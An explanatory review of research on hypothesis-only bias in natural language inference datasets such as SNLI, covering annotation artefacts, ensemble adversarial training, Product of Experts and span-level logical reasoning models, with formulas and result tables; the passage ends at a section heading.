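# Pasquale Minervini and Joe Stacey's work on hypothesis-only bias and robust natural language inference

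## What is hypothesis-only bias, and why is it a problem?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of labelling how one sentence, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise, which is taken as true. The hypothesis either follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Researchers have long used the task to check whether a computer model captures the meaning of sentences. In the large datasets for this task, however, the wording of the hypothesis alone is often enough to predict the label. This flaw is called hypothesis-only bias, and it means a model can score well without using the premise.

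Joe Stacey, Pasquale Minervini and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first was to train a model against a group of classifiers that tried to predict the label from the hypothesis (Stacey, Minervini and colleagues, 2020, *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training*). The second was to split the hypothesis into short stretches of words, have a model judge each one, and derive the label from those judgements by fixed rules (Stacey, Dubossarsky and colleagues, 2022, *Logical Reasoning with Span-Level Predictions for Interpretable and Robust NLI Models*).

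### How crowdworkers wrote the data

Both papers centre on SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, took captions of Flickr photographs as premises and hired about 2,500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to write the hypotheses. A worker saw the caption but not the photograph, and wrote one new caption for each label. The instructions gave an example for the premise "Two dogs are running through a field":

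- Entailment (definitely true): "There are animals outdoors."
- Neutral (might be true): "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- Contradiction (definitely false): "The pets are sitting on a couch."

This produced 570,152 pairs, about a hundred times as many as any comparable resource, split almost equally among the three labels. The labels are mostly sound. Bowman and colleagues had four more people label about a tenth of the pairs, and at least three of the five annotators agreed on 98% of these.

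The bias comes from habits people fall into when they have to write many hypotheses quickly. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) identified several of these habits in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. For a contradiction, workers used negation ("nobody", "no") or said the person in the picture was sleeping, which rules out almost any activity a caption might describe. They also often wrote "cat", probably because many of the photographs show dogs. For an entailment, they made the premise vaguer, changing a dog to an animal or a guitar to an instrument. For a neutral sentence, they added a purpose, a cause or an adjective. Some of these habits may come from the instructions, whose example contains "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause about a stick.

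The length of a hypothesis is also a clue to its label. The median neutral hypothesis has nine tokens (roughly, words), while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. Workers seem to have written some entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words found in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Gururangan and colleagues named such patterns annotation artefacts.

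### The measurements of 2018

In 2018, three groups measured the effect by training classifiers that saw only the hypothesis. Always guessing the most common label gets about 34% of the SNLI test set right. Gururangan and colleagues reached 67.0% with fastText, an off-the-shelf program that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and word pairs. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, reached 69.0% with a neural network. Tsuchiya, in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, got 63.3% with Naive Bayes, a much cruder method that multiplies together the evidence from single words. Accuracy varied with the classifier, but even the lowest score was nearly double the baseline.

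Poliak and colleagues ran the same check on ten datasets and beat the baseline of always guessing the most common label on six. The largest relative gains were on SNLI and its successor MNLI, the two datasets whose hypotheses people wrote for the dataset. They did not attribute every gain to artefacts. On one dataset, their classifier correctly accepted that experts are sentient and rejected that a campaign is. These judgements draw on knowledge about the world, although the task is to decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise.

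To find give-away words they computed, for each word *w* and label *l*, the share of the word's occurrences that come with that label:

$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\text{count}(w, l)}{\text{count}(w)}$$

They counted the word "sleeping" 108 times, and about 95 of those occurrences were in contradictions, giving it a score of 0.88. A word with no connection to the label would score about a third, or 36 occurrences. So a classifier that predicts "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "sleeping" is right about seven times in eight. It correctly labels "The dog is sleeping on the ground" when the premise describes a dog running through the woods, but it is wrong when the premise is "A dog is asleep on the ground", because it predicts "contradiction" whatever the premise is.

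Gururangan and colleagues cautioned that "even the most discriminative words are not very frequent". Of the five words they found most closely tied to contradiction in SNLI, none appears in more than 3.2% of that label's training sentences. A score of 67% therefore has to come from many small clues, so deleting a few words would not fix the dataset.

Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) introduced training against a single adversary in *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*. They also suggested that give-away words might not much affect a model that is given both sentences, because an ordinary model answered "contradiction" for only 24% of the hypotheses containing "sleeping". That number is hard to accept as it stands. If 88% of those hypotheses really are contradictions, the model could have labelled at most 36% of them correctly, yet it scored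 84% on SNLI as a whole.

### Why a high score can mislead

Researchers normally test a model on held-out examples from the dataset it was trained on. The same pool of workers wrote both the training and test examples, so both contain the artefacts, and the test doesn't distinguish a model that exploits them from one that compares the sentences.

Gururangan and colleagues tried to separate the two by splitting the SNLI test set. They put the examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got right into an "easy" part and the rest into a "hard" part, now known as SNLI-hard. ESIM, one of the best models of the time, scored 85.8% overall, 92.6% on the easy part and 71.3% on the hard part. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artefacts. The gap alone doesn't quite prove this, because the examples on which one classifier fails are likely to include more than their share of odd sentences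 and doubtful labels, which would also be difficult for a model that didn't rely on artefacts.

In a second, more direct experiment, Tsuchiya took two neural networks trained on full pairs and replaced every word of the premise with a placeholder at test time. One of them still labelled 54.1% of the test set correctly, so it had learned to classify a good part of SNLI without the premise. Its accuracy was 66.0% on the examples his Naive Bayes classifier could solve and 33.7%, about chance, on the rest.

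Removing the easy examples doesn't solve the problem either. Gururangan and colleagues pointed out that removing every contradiction containing "no" makes the word a sign of the other two labels. The easy examples also contain knowledge a model should have, such as that a dog is an animal. This is why researchers are interested in changing how models train on the data they have.

### What the other test sets measure

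If a model depends on the habits of SNLI's writers, it should do worse on examples that lack those habits. SNLI-hard is the closest such test because it keeps SNLI's captions and workers and drops only the examples that a hypothesis-only classifier labels correctly. It may still contain artefacts that the classifier missed.

MNLI covers different subject matter from SNLI. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) collected 433,000 pairs from ten genres, including fiction, government documents and telephone conversations. Five genres appear in the training data. The "matched" test set comes from those five and the "mismatched" set from the other five, but both are out-of-distribution for a model trained on SNLI, meaning they differ from its training data. Performance drops when the training and test corpora differ.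 ESIM scored 86.7% on SNLI after training on SNLI, but 60.7% after training on MNLI. MNLI is an imperfect test of debiasing because its workers followed much the same instructions as SNLI's. Negation signals contradiction in both corpora, so some of the biases a model learns from SNLI can also raise its score on MNLI.

SICK, a set of about 10,000 pairs, is less biased in this way. Its makers derived the sentences from image and video captions using hand-written rules, then asked people to label the pairs. Tsuchiya found its vocabulary very close to SNLI's, yet his hypothesis-only classifier scored 56.7%, the same as always answering "neutral". Poliak and colleagues also found no gain over that baseline. Any SICK score should therefore be compared with 57% rather than the one third expected from random guessing.

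HANS targets a different shortcut. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models assume entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. They generated 30,000 pairs from templates, and in half of them this assumption gives the wrong label. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%. The four models they trained on MNLI nearly always gave that answer, so their accuracy was almost perfect on pairs where the shortcut works and mostly below 10% where it fails. Since the shortcut needs both sentences, removing hypothesis-only bias gives no particular reason to expect a better score on HANS.

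All of these model scores are dated, because they come from small networks trained specially for NLI and the field has moved on to large language models. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues noted in *Lost in Inference* (2024) that GPT-3's was the only major release of such a model to report an NLI result. They examined 40 MNLI answers that Llama 3.1 405B had supposedly got wrong and found some ambiguity in every one. The lasting contribution of the older work is its method of removing the input a model should need and measuring how much of its score remains.

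### Product of Experts

Stacey, Minervini and their co-authors compare both of their methods with Product of Experts, which Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, applied to NLI. (Two other groups had the same idea at about the same time.) The method trains two models side by side: a biased one, B, whose only input is the hypothesis *h*, and the main one, M, whose input is the full pair *x*. During training it multiplies their probabilities for each label *y* and rescales the products so that they sum to one:

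$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p_B(y \mid h)\; p_M(y \mid x)}{\sum_k p_B(k \mid h)\; p_M(k \mid x)}$$

The main model learns from the error of this combined prediction. Suppose the right label is contradiction and the main model gives each label a probability of one third. If the biased model does the same, the combined prediction gives the right label 0.33, and training adjusts the main model in proportion to the remaining 0.67. If the biased model instead gives contradiction 0.8 because of the word "sleeping", the combined prediction is also 0.8, and the adjustment is proportional to only 0.2. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples whose labels the biased model can't predict from the hypothesis. The biased model is discarded after training. With the same kind of network that Poliak and colleagues had used, the method added 4.8 points on SNLI-hard; with BERT, a stronger pretrained model,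 it added 1.6. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues preferred this method to removing the bias from the model's representation of the hypothesis, arguing that the clues may include information the task requires. The approach is still in use, for instance in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026).

### The authors and an earlier attempt

Minervini had already worked on the reliability of NLI models at University College London (UCL). Minervini and Riedel (2018), in *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge*, started from five rules that any sensible set of answers should obey:

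- every sentence entails itself;
- if A contradicts B, then B contradicts A;
- if A entails B, then B does not contradict A;
- if A is neutral towards B, then B does not contradict A;
- if A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C.

Models broke these rules often. When a model held that one SNLI sentence contradicted another, it failed to say the same with the order reversed in between 10% and 46% of cases, depending on the model. Minervini and Riedel turned each rule into a penalty: the probability of the "if" part minus the probability of the "then" part, or zero if that is negative. A model that gives 0.9 to "A contradicts B" and 0.2 to "B contradicts A" pays 0.7. A search procedure altered sentences to make the penalty as large as possible, while a language model screened out gibberish, and the NLI model then trained to reduce the penalty on what the search had found. ("Adversarial"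 refers here to that search. In the 2020 paper it refers to classifiers.)

Accuracy on SNLI rose by at most 0.3 points. The gains were large on test sets made from the pairs where models had been least consistent, in one case from 47.4% to 83.3%. Because those pairs were chosen for the same fault that the training penalised, the gains are good evidence that the models became more consistent, but weaker evidence that they became better at inference in general.

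Sebastian Riedel also co-authored the 2020 paper, with Stacey as first author and Minervini, Haim Dubossarsky and Tim Rocktäschel as the other co-authors. All were at UCL except Dubossarsky, who was at Cambridge. By 2022 Stacey had moved to Imperial College London, where his co-author Marek Rei also worked; Minervini was at Edinburgh and UCL, and Dubossarsky was at Queen Mary University of London. Both papers appeared at EMNLP, one of the main conferences in natural language processing. The 2022 paper uses logical rules again, but they now determine the label, whereas in 2018 the model was only penalized during training for breaking them.

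## Can an ensemble of adversaries remove the bias?

In 2019, Belinkov and colleagues trained an NLI model against a single adversary, a classifier that received only the hypothesis's representation, the vector of numbers produced by the model's encoder. While the adversary learned to predict the label from that vector, the encoder learned to produce vectors that made it fail. But when Belinkov and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on the same vectors, it predicted the label almost as well as an ordinary hypothesis-only model. The representation still contained the bias, in a form that the first adversary no longer detected.

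Some of the bias may already be present in the encoder's input. A classifier reached 63.26% accuracy on the output of a frozen encoder with random weights, against 34.28% for always guessing the most common label. Belinkov and colleagues pointed to the word embeddings, the pretrained vectors for single words that the encoder takes as input. They had left these unchanged during training and suggested that later work might apply the adversary to them too.

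In 2020, Stacey and colleagues instead added more adversaries. Elazar and Goldberg had already used up to five in 2018 to hide the demographic traits of Twitter users, but with more than five their network could no longer learn its main task.

### Why train against an adversary at all

Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, gave the approach a justification from probability. Suppose a model had to guess the premise *P* from the hypothesis *H* and the label *y*. Give-away words would be useless, because all they reveal is the label, which the model already has. By Bayes' rule, the quantity to maximise is

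$$\log p(P \mid H, y) = \log p(y \mid P, H) + \log p(P \mid H) - \log p(y \mid H)$$

The first term rewards predicting the label from both sentences, as ordinary training does. The last term penalises how well the label can be predicted from the hypothesis alone, which an adversary estimates. Belinkov and colleagues treated the middle term as a constant by assuming that premise and hypothesis are independent when the label is unknown. This is false for SNLI, whose workers wrote each hypothesis about a particular caption, so the formula motivates the method but doesn't prove that it works.

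They also tried it on a toy language in which a hypothesis follows from a premise if both start with the same letter. In the training data they added a "c" to every hypothesis that followed. An ordinary model learned to look for the "c" and scored 50% on test data without it. With enough weight on the adversary, the model scored 100%.

### The 2020 method

Stacey and colleagues built on InferSent, a network that encodes each sentence separately. One encoder turns the hypothesis and the premise into vectors. The NLI classifier receives both vectors, their difference and their element-by-element product. Each of *n* adversaries receives the hypothesis vector and nothing else. All the parts train together on one objective:

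$$\min_{\theta_e,\,\theta_c}\;\max_{\theta_a}\;\sum_{(h,p,y)}\left[(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}(y,\hat{y})-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}(y,\hat{y}_{a_i})\right]$$

Here θ with the subscripts *e*, *c* and *a* stands for the weights of the encoder, the NLI classifier and the adversaries. The loss of a prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives the right label, so a confident correct answer has a loss close to zero. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the adversaries count relative to the main task. They share that weight equally, so adding adversaries doesn't increase their total influence.

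Take λ = 0.5 and two adversaries. Suppose the NLI classifier gives the right label a probability of 0.8, for a loss of 0.22, and each adversary gives it 0.7, for a loss of 0.36. The objective is then

$$0.5 \times 0.22 - 0.25 \times (0.36 + 0.36) = -0.07$$

If the encoder changes the hypothesis vector so that one adversary can only guess, that adversary assigns each label a probability of one third, its loss rises to ln 3 = 1.10, and the objective falls to −0.25. If both adversaries can only guess, the objective falls to −0.44. Training adjusts the encoder to lower the objective, which favours hypothesis vectors that leave both adversaries guessing. It adjusts the adversaries' weights to raise the objective.

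Gradient reversal, which Ganin and Lempitsky introduced in 2015, lets all this happen in a single pass. A network normally learns by sending a gradient backwards through its layers and using it to adjust each weight to reduce the loss. Gradient reversal adds a step between the encoder and the adversaries that multiplies this gradient by a negative constant. The adversaries get the ordinary gradient and improve, while the encoder gets the reversed one and changes in ways that make the adversaries worse.

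The intuition for using several adversaries is that an encoder can hide the clues from one adversary by moving them to a part of the vector that adversary isn't currently using. Twenty adversaries with different starting weights leave fewer such places. Stacey and colleagues trained an extra classifier alongside a single adversary, without letting it influence the encoder, and the extra classifier still reached 58% by the end of training, which supports this idea but doesn't prove it. Linear classifiers trained to the end on the same fixed vectors would reach much the same solution, so twenty of them can differ usefully only because the encoder keeps changing before they settle.

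### How much bias the ensemble removes

Stacey and colleagues measured the remaining bias with a relearning test. They froze the trained encoder, trained 20 new classifiers on its hypothesis vectors from random starting points, and reported the accuracy of the best one. The results, in per cent, were:

| Adversaries in training | Vector of 256 numbers | Vector of 512 | Vector of 1,024 | Vector of 2,048 |
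|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 65 | 65 | 66 | 66 |
| one | 44 | 52 | 58 | 62 |
| five | 42 | 45 | 53 | 58 |
| ten | 43 | 44 | 52 | 57 |
| twenty | 44 | 44 | 52 | 53 |

Removing the bias from larger sentence vectors takes more adversaries. With 2,048 dimensions, the size Belinkov and colleagues had used, one adversary reduces the bias only to about the level of the random encoder, while twenty reduce it well below that. With 256 dimensions, one adversary achieves most of the reduction, and more than five bring no further improvement.

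To check that this wasn't luck, Stacey and colleagues repeated the training with ten random seeds each for one and five adversaries. With five adversaries instead of one, mean relearned accuracy fell from 49.8% to 45.8% at 512 numbers, from 58.9% to 52.6% at 1,024 and from 61.6% to 58.7% at 2,048. All three drops are statistically significant after a correction for testing four sizes. At 256, the difference was 0.6 points and not significant. They ran no such test for 20 adversaries, so there is less evidence for the 53% figure than for the advantage of five adversaries over one.

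The choice of λ doesn't explain the result either. They tried values from 0.001 to 0.999, and 20 adversaries consistently removed more bias than one. A single adversary reduced the bias only when λ was 0.9 or more, and NLI accuracy then dropped sharply. This suggested to them that the encoder was losing useful information about the hypothesis along with the bias. With 20 adversaries, NLI accuracy didn't drop sharply even at the highest values of λ.

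### What stays behind

A relearned accuracy of 53% is far above the 34% from guessing. After ordinary training, accuracy with the 2,048-number vector is 32 points above guessing, and using 20 adversaries removes 13 of those points. With a 256-number vector, the best result is a reduction of 23 points out of 31.

These figures also come from linear classifiers, which can only add up weighted entries of the vector. Stacey and colleagues repeated the test with multi-layer perceptrons, which can pick up combinations of entries:

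| Vector and ensemble | Adversaries | Linear classifier relearns | Non-linear classifier relearns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 numbers, 10 adversaries | linear | 56% | 66% |
| 2,048 numbers, 10 adversaries | non-linear | 61% | 62% |
| 512 numbers, 5 adversaries | linear | 44% | 66% |
| 512 numbers, 5 adversaries | non-linear | 55% | 60% |

After an encoder is trained against linear adversaries, a non-linear classifier can still get 66% accuracy from it, as much as a linear classifier gets from an encoder with no debiasing. Training against non-linear adversaries lowers the non-linear classifier's accuracy somewhat, but it leaves more bias that a linear classifier can recover. Stacey and colleagues thought that a larger number of non-linear adversaries might be needed, and left the question open.

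They argue that if a classifier cannot relearn the bias from the frozen vectors, a model that puts this classifier on top of those vectors will not be influenced by the bias. They claim this only for linear classifiers and warn that a non-linear one may still detect the bias. The reasoning is sound, but the results don't meet its condition, because linear classifiers relearned some of the bias at every size. The experiments support the weaker claim that a linear classifier has less bias to draw on, not their statement that they "conclusively show" a model with a linear classifier won't use it.

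### Do the models do better on other data?

Stacey and colleagues trained their models on SNLI and tested them on 12 other datasets. On average across all 13 datasets, including SNLI, the ensemble beat a model without debiasing by 2.5 points. A single adversary gained 1.6 points, and Product of Experts, which trains the main model alongside a deliberately biased one, gained 1.2.

The result with the best statistical support is on SNLI-hard, the examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. Compared with ten baseline models, 20 adversaries gained 1.6 points (p = 0.015) and one adversary gained 1.1 (p = 0.07). Stacey and colleagues did not test the half-point difference between one adversary and 20, which would show the value of an ensemble.

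The overall average is much less solid, because two datasets supply most of it. FN+ and SPRL are collections that other researchers had converted into NLI form from older resources on word meaning and on the roles of participants in an event. The last row of this table is a recalculation from the published figures, which Stacey and colleagues did not make:

| Change from baseline, in points | Product of Experts | 1 adversary | Ensemble |
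|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 13 sets | +1.2 | +1.6 | +2.5 |
| FN+ | +0.7 | +6.8 | +12.2 |
| SPRL | +9.2 | +10.3 | +13.5 |
| SNLI | −3.9 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| SNLI-hard | +4.2 | +1.2 | +1.7 |
| Average without FN+, SPRL and SNLI | +1.0 | +0.3 | +0.6 |

(The +0.3 includes an entry for SICK as a loss because their text implies one, although the entry is printed without a sign.) The ensemble's gains over the 13 sets total 32.3 points, and 25.7 of those, or about four fifths, come from FN+ and SPRL. On the ten sets that remain in the last row, Product of Experts does slightly better than the ensemble. It also does clearly better on SNLI-hard, the set closest to the problem that both methods address, but it loses 3.9 points on SNLI.

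The two large gains are hard to interpret. Both datasets have only two labels, entailed and not entailed, so random guessing scores about 50%. The ensemble raised the baseline's score from 38.4% to 50.6% on FN+ and from 30.4% to 43.9% on SPRL. A model can improve that much just by changing how often it answers "entailment", without getting better at judging the pairs. Something similar seems to have happened in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, where Belinkov and colleagues also trained a model on pairs with randomly swapped premises. That model gained 31 points on SICK, but its score of 56.75% is almost exactly what always answering "neutral" would get there.

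The baselines also vary. In that same paper, a very similar network without any debiasing scored 50.9% on FN+ and 52.5% on the semantic-roles data. Against those baselines, the ensemble would show no gain on either dataset. Even the direction of the effect on SNLI-hard differs between the two papers. In Belinkov and colleagues' experiments, a single adversary lowered the score by 1.75 points, and by 4.2 when they gave it more weight. They thought SNLI-hard might still contain biases, which would make it a poor test of the benefit.

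### Which data did they tune on?

Out-of-distribution results also depend on how researchers choose settings such as λ. Stacey and colleagues write that they picked those with the highest accuracy on "a validation set", in line with Belinkov and colleagues. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, that meant validation data from the target. For each target dataset, Belinkov and colleagues tried six values for each of two settings, selected the best of the resulting models on that dataset's own development set, and reported its test score. (For MNLI they tuned on one half of the development data and tested on the other, and for one diagnostic set they tuned on MNLI.)

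The reported gains therefore come from a different model for each target, chosen with labelled examples from that target, rather than from one model that does better everywhere. Even if debiasing only made scores vary, picking the best of 36 models would still tend to beat a single untuned baseline. Stacey's own later paper with Alazraki and colleagues, *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (2025), lists the 2020 ensemble under methods with out-of-distribution tuning. It puts the single adversary and Product of Experts in the same group, so the tuning weakens the three methods' comparison with the baseline more than their comparison with each other.

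### Does robustness require a less biased representation?

Stacey and colleagues concluded that the more bias they removed from the representation, the better the model generalised. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found the opposite pattern for other methods. They fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained transformer, with Product of Experts and two related methods, one that gives less weight to examples a biased model gets right and one that makes the main model less confident on them. They then trained a linear probe, a small classifier, to detect from the frozen representation whether the hypothesis contained a negation such as "no" or "nobody". They trained other probes to detect word overlap between the two sentences.

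They scored each probe by compression, which is how many times fewer bits it takes to transmit the answers with the representation than without it. A score of 1 means the representation doesn't help. On SNLI, ordinary fine-tuning gave a compression of 3.48 for negation and 80.5% accuracy on SNLI-hard. Product of Experts gave 5.23 and 82.4%, so the model was more robust and negation was easier to extract. Across models, the correlation between robustness and extractability was positive in six of seven comparisons, from 0.29 to 0.76, and negative (−0.26) for negation on MNLI. Each correlation covers only six to eight models, so none is strong evidence on its own. A more convincing result is that overlap became steadily easier to extract as they strengthened one of the methods step by step.

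Mendelson and Belinkov's result shows that a model can become more robust without losing the bias from its representation. The 2020 results already suggested this, since Product of Experts gained the most on SNLI-hard without trying to remove the bias from the representation. But Mendelson and Belinkov tested no adversarial method, so their result doesn't show that adversarial removal is useless. The two studies also used different networks, and in 2025 Stacey and colleagues knew of no work in which adversarial removal had succeeded on a transformer NLI model.

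The relearning test also measures how well the hypothesis predicts the label, while the negation probe tests only whether a certain kind of word is present. A model needs to register "nobody" to understand a sentence, and it can do so without treating the word as proof of contradiction. Mendelson and Belinkov noted that easier extraction is not necessarily bad. Stacey and colleagues claim that generalisation improves with each further reduction in bias, but they tested only three levels (no adversary, one and 20) and rely on an average that depends on two datasets, which is too little to establish a general relationship.

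On BERT, however, removal and robustness can go together. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, repeated the probing and confirmed that Product of Experts, confidence regularisation and reweighting all make bias easier to extract. Their own method acts directly on the representation, pulling together examples that share a label but differ in their biased features and pushing apart examples that have similar biased features but different labels. On SNLI this cut the compression for negation from 4.08 to 2.25, although the probe was still right 85% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

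Accuracy rose on all their out-of-distribution tests. The one most like SNLI-hard is a fact-checking set designed so that the claim alone doesn't give away the verdict. Ordinary BERT scored 56.5% on it, Product of Experts 62.2% and the new method 63.3%. The new method, with its cleaner representation, therefore scored about one point higher than Product of Experts, which had made the bias easier to find. The difference was larger on SNLI's own development set, where Product of Experts lost seven points and the new method lost none.

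## Does judging a hypothesis span by span make a model more interpretable and robust?

The 2020 ensemble tried to remove the bias from a model's representation. In 2022, Stacey and colleagues instead changed how the model arrives at a label. With their method, Span Logical Reasoning (SLR-NLI), a reader can see which spans (runs of consecutive words) in the hypothesis led to the label.

### From spans to a label

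SLR-NLI uses spaCy, a text-processing program, to find the noun phrases in the hypothesis. Each span runs from the end of one noun phrase to the end of the next, and any remaining words form a final span. In the paper's example, the premise is "the man in the black wetsuit is walking out of the water" and the hypothesis is "a man in a wetsuit walks out of the water carrying a surfboard". The hypothesis splits into "a man", "in a wetsuit", "walks out of the water" and "carrying a surfboard".

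Sometimes the meaning depends on words that are further apart, so the method also joins two or three neighbouring short spans into longer ones, such as "walks out of the water carrying a surfboard". With these, the example has nine spans.

BERT reads the premise with one span at a time, while a mask hides the rest of the hypothesis, and produces a vector for each pairing. Two small detectors then score that vector between 0 and 1. One looks for spans that contradict the premise, and the other for neutral spans. A score above 0.5 counts as a detection, and the label follows from three rules:

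1. If any span is a contradiction, the label is contradiction.
2. If there is no contradiction but at least one neutral span, the label is neutral.
3. If there is neither, the label is entailment.

These scores for the surfboard example are invented for illustration:

| Span | Contradiction score | Neutral score |
|---|---|---|
| a man | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| in a wetsuit | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| walks out of the water | 0.05 | 0.08 |
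| carrying a surfboard | 0.20 | 0.92 |

No contradiction score is above 0.5, so the first rule doesn't apply. One neutral score is, so the label is neutral. Longer spans that include the surfboard would probably score high too, but the explanation includes only the smallest spans that account for the decision, in this case "carrying a surfboard". If that span's contradiction score had been 0.6, the label would have been contradiction, whatever the neutral scores were.

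### Learning about spans from sentence labels

SNLI has labels for whole sentence pairs but none for spans. SLR-NLI gets around this with an attention layer in each detector, which decides how much each span counts. If *h* with the subscript *i* is BERT's vector for span *i*, the span's score is

$$\tilde a_i = \sigma\big(W_2\tanh(W_1 h_i + b_1) + b_2\big)$$

The *W*s and *b*s are weights that the detector learns, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores gives the attention weights. These weights combine a second set of span scores, *L* with the subscript *i*, into one score for the sentence:

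$$a_i = \frac{\tilde a_i}{\sum_k \tilde a_k}, \qquad L = \sum_i a_i L_i$$

Each detector trains on the sum of two losses, where *y* is 1 if the hypothesis should contain a span of the detector's kind and 0 if it should not:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{sent}} = \big(\sigma(W_3 L + b_3) - y\big)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}^{\text{span}} = \big(\max_i \tilde a_i - y\big)^2$$

The span loss depends only on the highest score. When *y* is 0, that score has to approach zero, so all the others must too. When *y* is 1, a single high score is enough to keep the loss low. The correct label in the surfboard example is neutral, so the neutral detector's span loss is (0.92 − 1)² = 0.006. If the correct label were entailment, the loss would be 0.92² = 0.85, and training would push the surfboard's score down.

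Stacey and colleagues include the sentence loss because they found that it improved the span decisions. They discard the sentence score *L* after training because it mixes information from all the spans and would hide which span was responsible for the prediction.

The value of *y* follows from the label of the pair:

| Label of the pair | *y* for the contradiction detector | *y* for the neutral detector |
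|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0 | 0 |
| Neutral | 0 | 1 |
| Contradiction | 1 | not trained |

The neutral detector is not trained on contradictions because their label doesn't show whether the hypothesis contains a neutral span. Given the wetsuit premise, "a man is sitting in a car" and "a tall man is sitting in a car" are both contradictions, but only the second has a neutral span, "a tall man".

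These losses don't specify which span makes a hypothesis neutral, so the model has to learn this by comparing examples. "A man" also occurs in many entailed hypotheses, where its neutral score has to stay low, so the surfboard is the more likely reason for the neutral label. The model can also learn a shortcut this way, such as giving "sleeping" a high contradiction score whatever the premise is.

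### What does the logic cost in accuracy?

SLR-NLI scores 90.33% on the SNLI test set and ordinary BERT scores 90.77%, both averaged over five training runs. On SICK the scores are 85.43% and 85.52%. Stacey and colleagues contrast the SNLI result with those of three earlier logic-based systems, which they list as 81.2%, 84.53% and 87.8%.

The lowest figure comes from Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring End-to-End Differentiable Natural Logic Modeling*. Their network compares each word of the hypothesis with the premise and predicts one of seven logical relations, such as equivalence ("mom" and "mother"), entailment ("cat" and "animal") or exclusion ("cat" and "dog"). It then combines these relations from left to right using a fixed table. This method, called natural logic, works directly on the wording of sentences, without translating them into formal notation.

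Feng, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Neuro-symbolic Natural Logic with Introspective Revision for Natural Language Inference*, moved from words to phrases and used GPT-2, a pretrained language model. They trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding sequences of relations that led to the right label. Their system treats negation as a separate step. "The child loves sports" doesn't entail "The kid likes table tennis", because the child may love only other sports. When both sentences are negated, the inference holds, and the system reverses the relation between "sports" and "table tennis". SLR-NLI has no such step, and would keep "doesn't like table tennis" as one span and rely on BERT to process the negation.

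*Weakly Supervised Explainable Phrasal Reasoning with Neural Fuzzy Logic* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the system most similar to SLR-NLI. The system pairs phrases from the two sentences, labels each pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral, and applies nearly the same rules as SLR-NLI, but with probabilities instead of hard decisions.

The three accuracies are not directly comparable with SLR-NLI's, because the systems start from different networks. The 2020 system uses no pretrained language model at all. The 87.8% belongs to a variant of the 2022 system with one component removed, while the full system scores 87.5%. Wu and colleagues' 84.53% comes from a version that leaves its language model unchanged, and a later version of their paper also reports 87.56% with fine-tuning. A fairer comparison sets each system against an ordinary model built on the same or a similar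 network:

| System | With logic | Without logic | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, 2020 | 81.2% | 88.0% (ESIM) | −6.8 |
| Wu and colleagues, fine-tuned | 87.56% | 91.4% (Sentence-BERT) | −3.8 |
| Feng and colleagues, 2022, full system | 87.5% | 89.5% (GPT-2) | −2.0 |
| SLR-NLI | 90.33% | 90.77% (BERT) | −0.4 |

SLR-NLI still loses the least accuracy, but its lead over the 2022 system shrinks from 2.5 points to 1.6. When it uses DeBERTa, which is a stronger pretrained model, and some extra training on human explanations, the drop in accuracy is 0.17 points (91.48% against 91.65%).

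This is surprising, because hiding the rest of the sentence had lowered accuracy in earlier work. When Feng and colleagues masked the other phrases of the hypothesis, accuracy fell from 87.5% to 75.9%, partly, they thought, because masking disrupted GPT-2's pretrained structure. Wu and colleagues got 79.36% when their classifier saw only the phrases and 87.56% when it also received features of the whole sentences. But adding those features made the phrase labels agree less with human labels, and Wu and colleagues concluded that such features let a model "bypass meaningful reasoning".

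The longer spans may explain part of SLR-NLI's success. A hypothesis such as "the woman is young" has only two short spans, so joining them recreates the whole sentence, and the method as described makes no exception for this. Short hypotheses are common in SNLI. So Stacey and colleagues' statement that they never train or evaluate on full sentence pairs seems to hold only for hypotheses with more than three short spans. They don't report the model's accuracy with short spans alone, which would show how much accuracy it loses by giving a detailed explanation.

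### Do the spans match human explanations?

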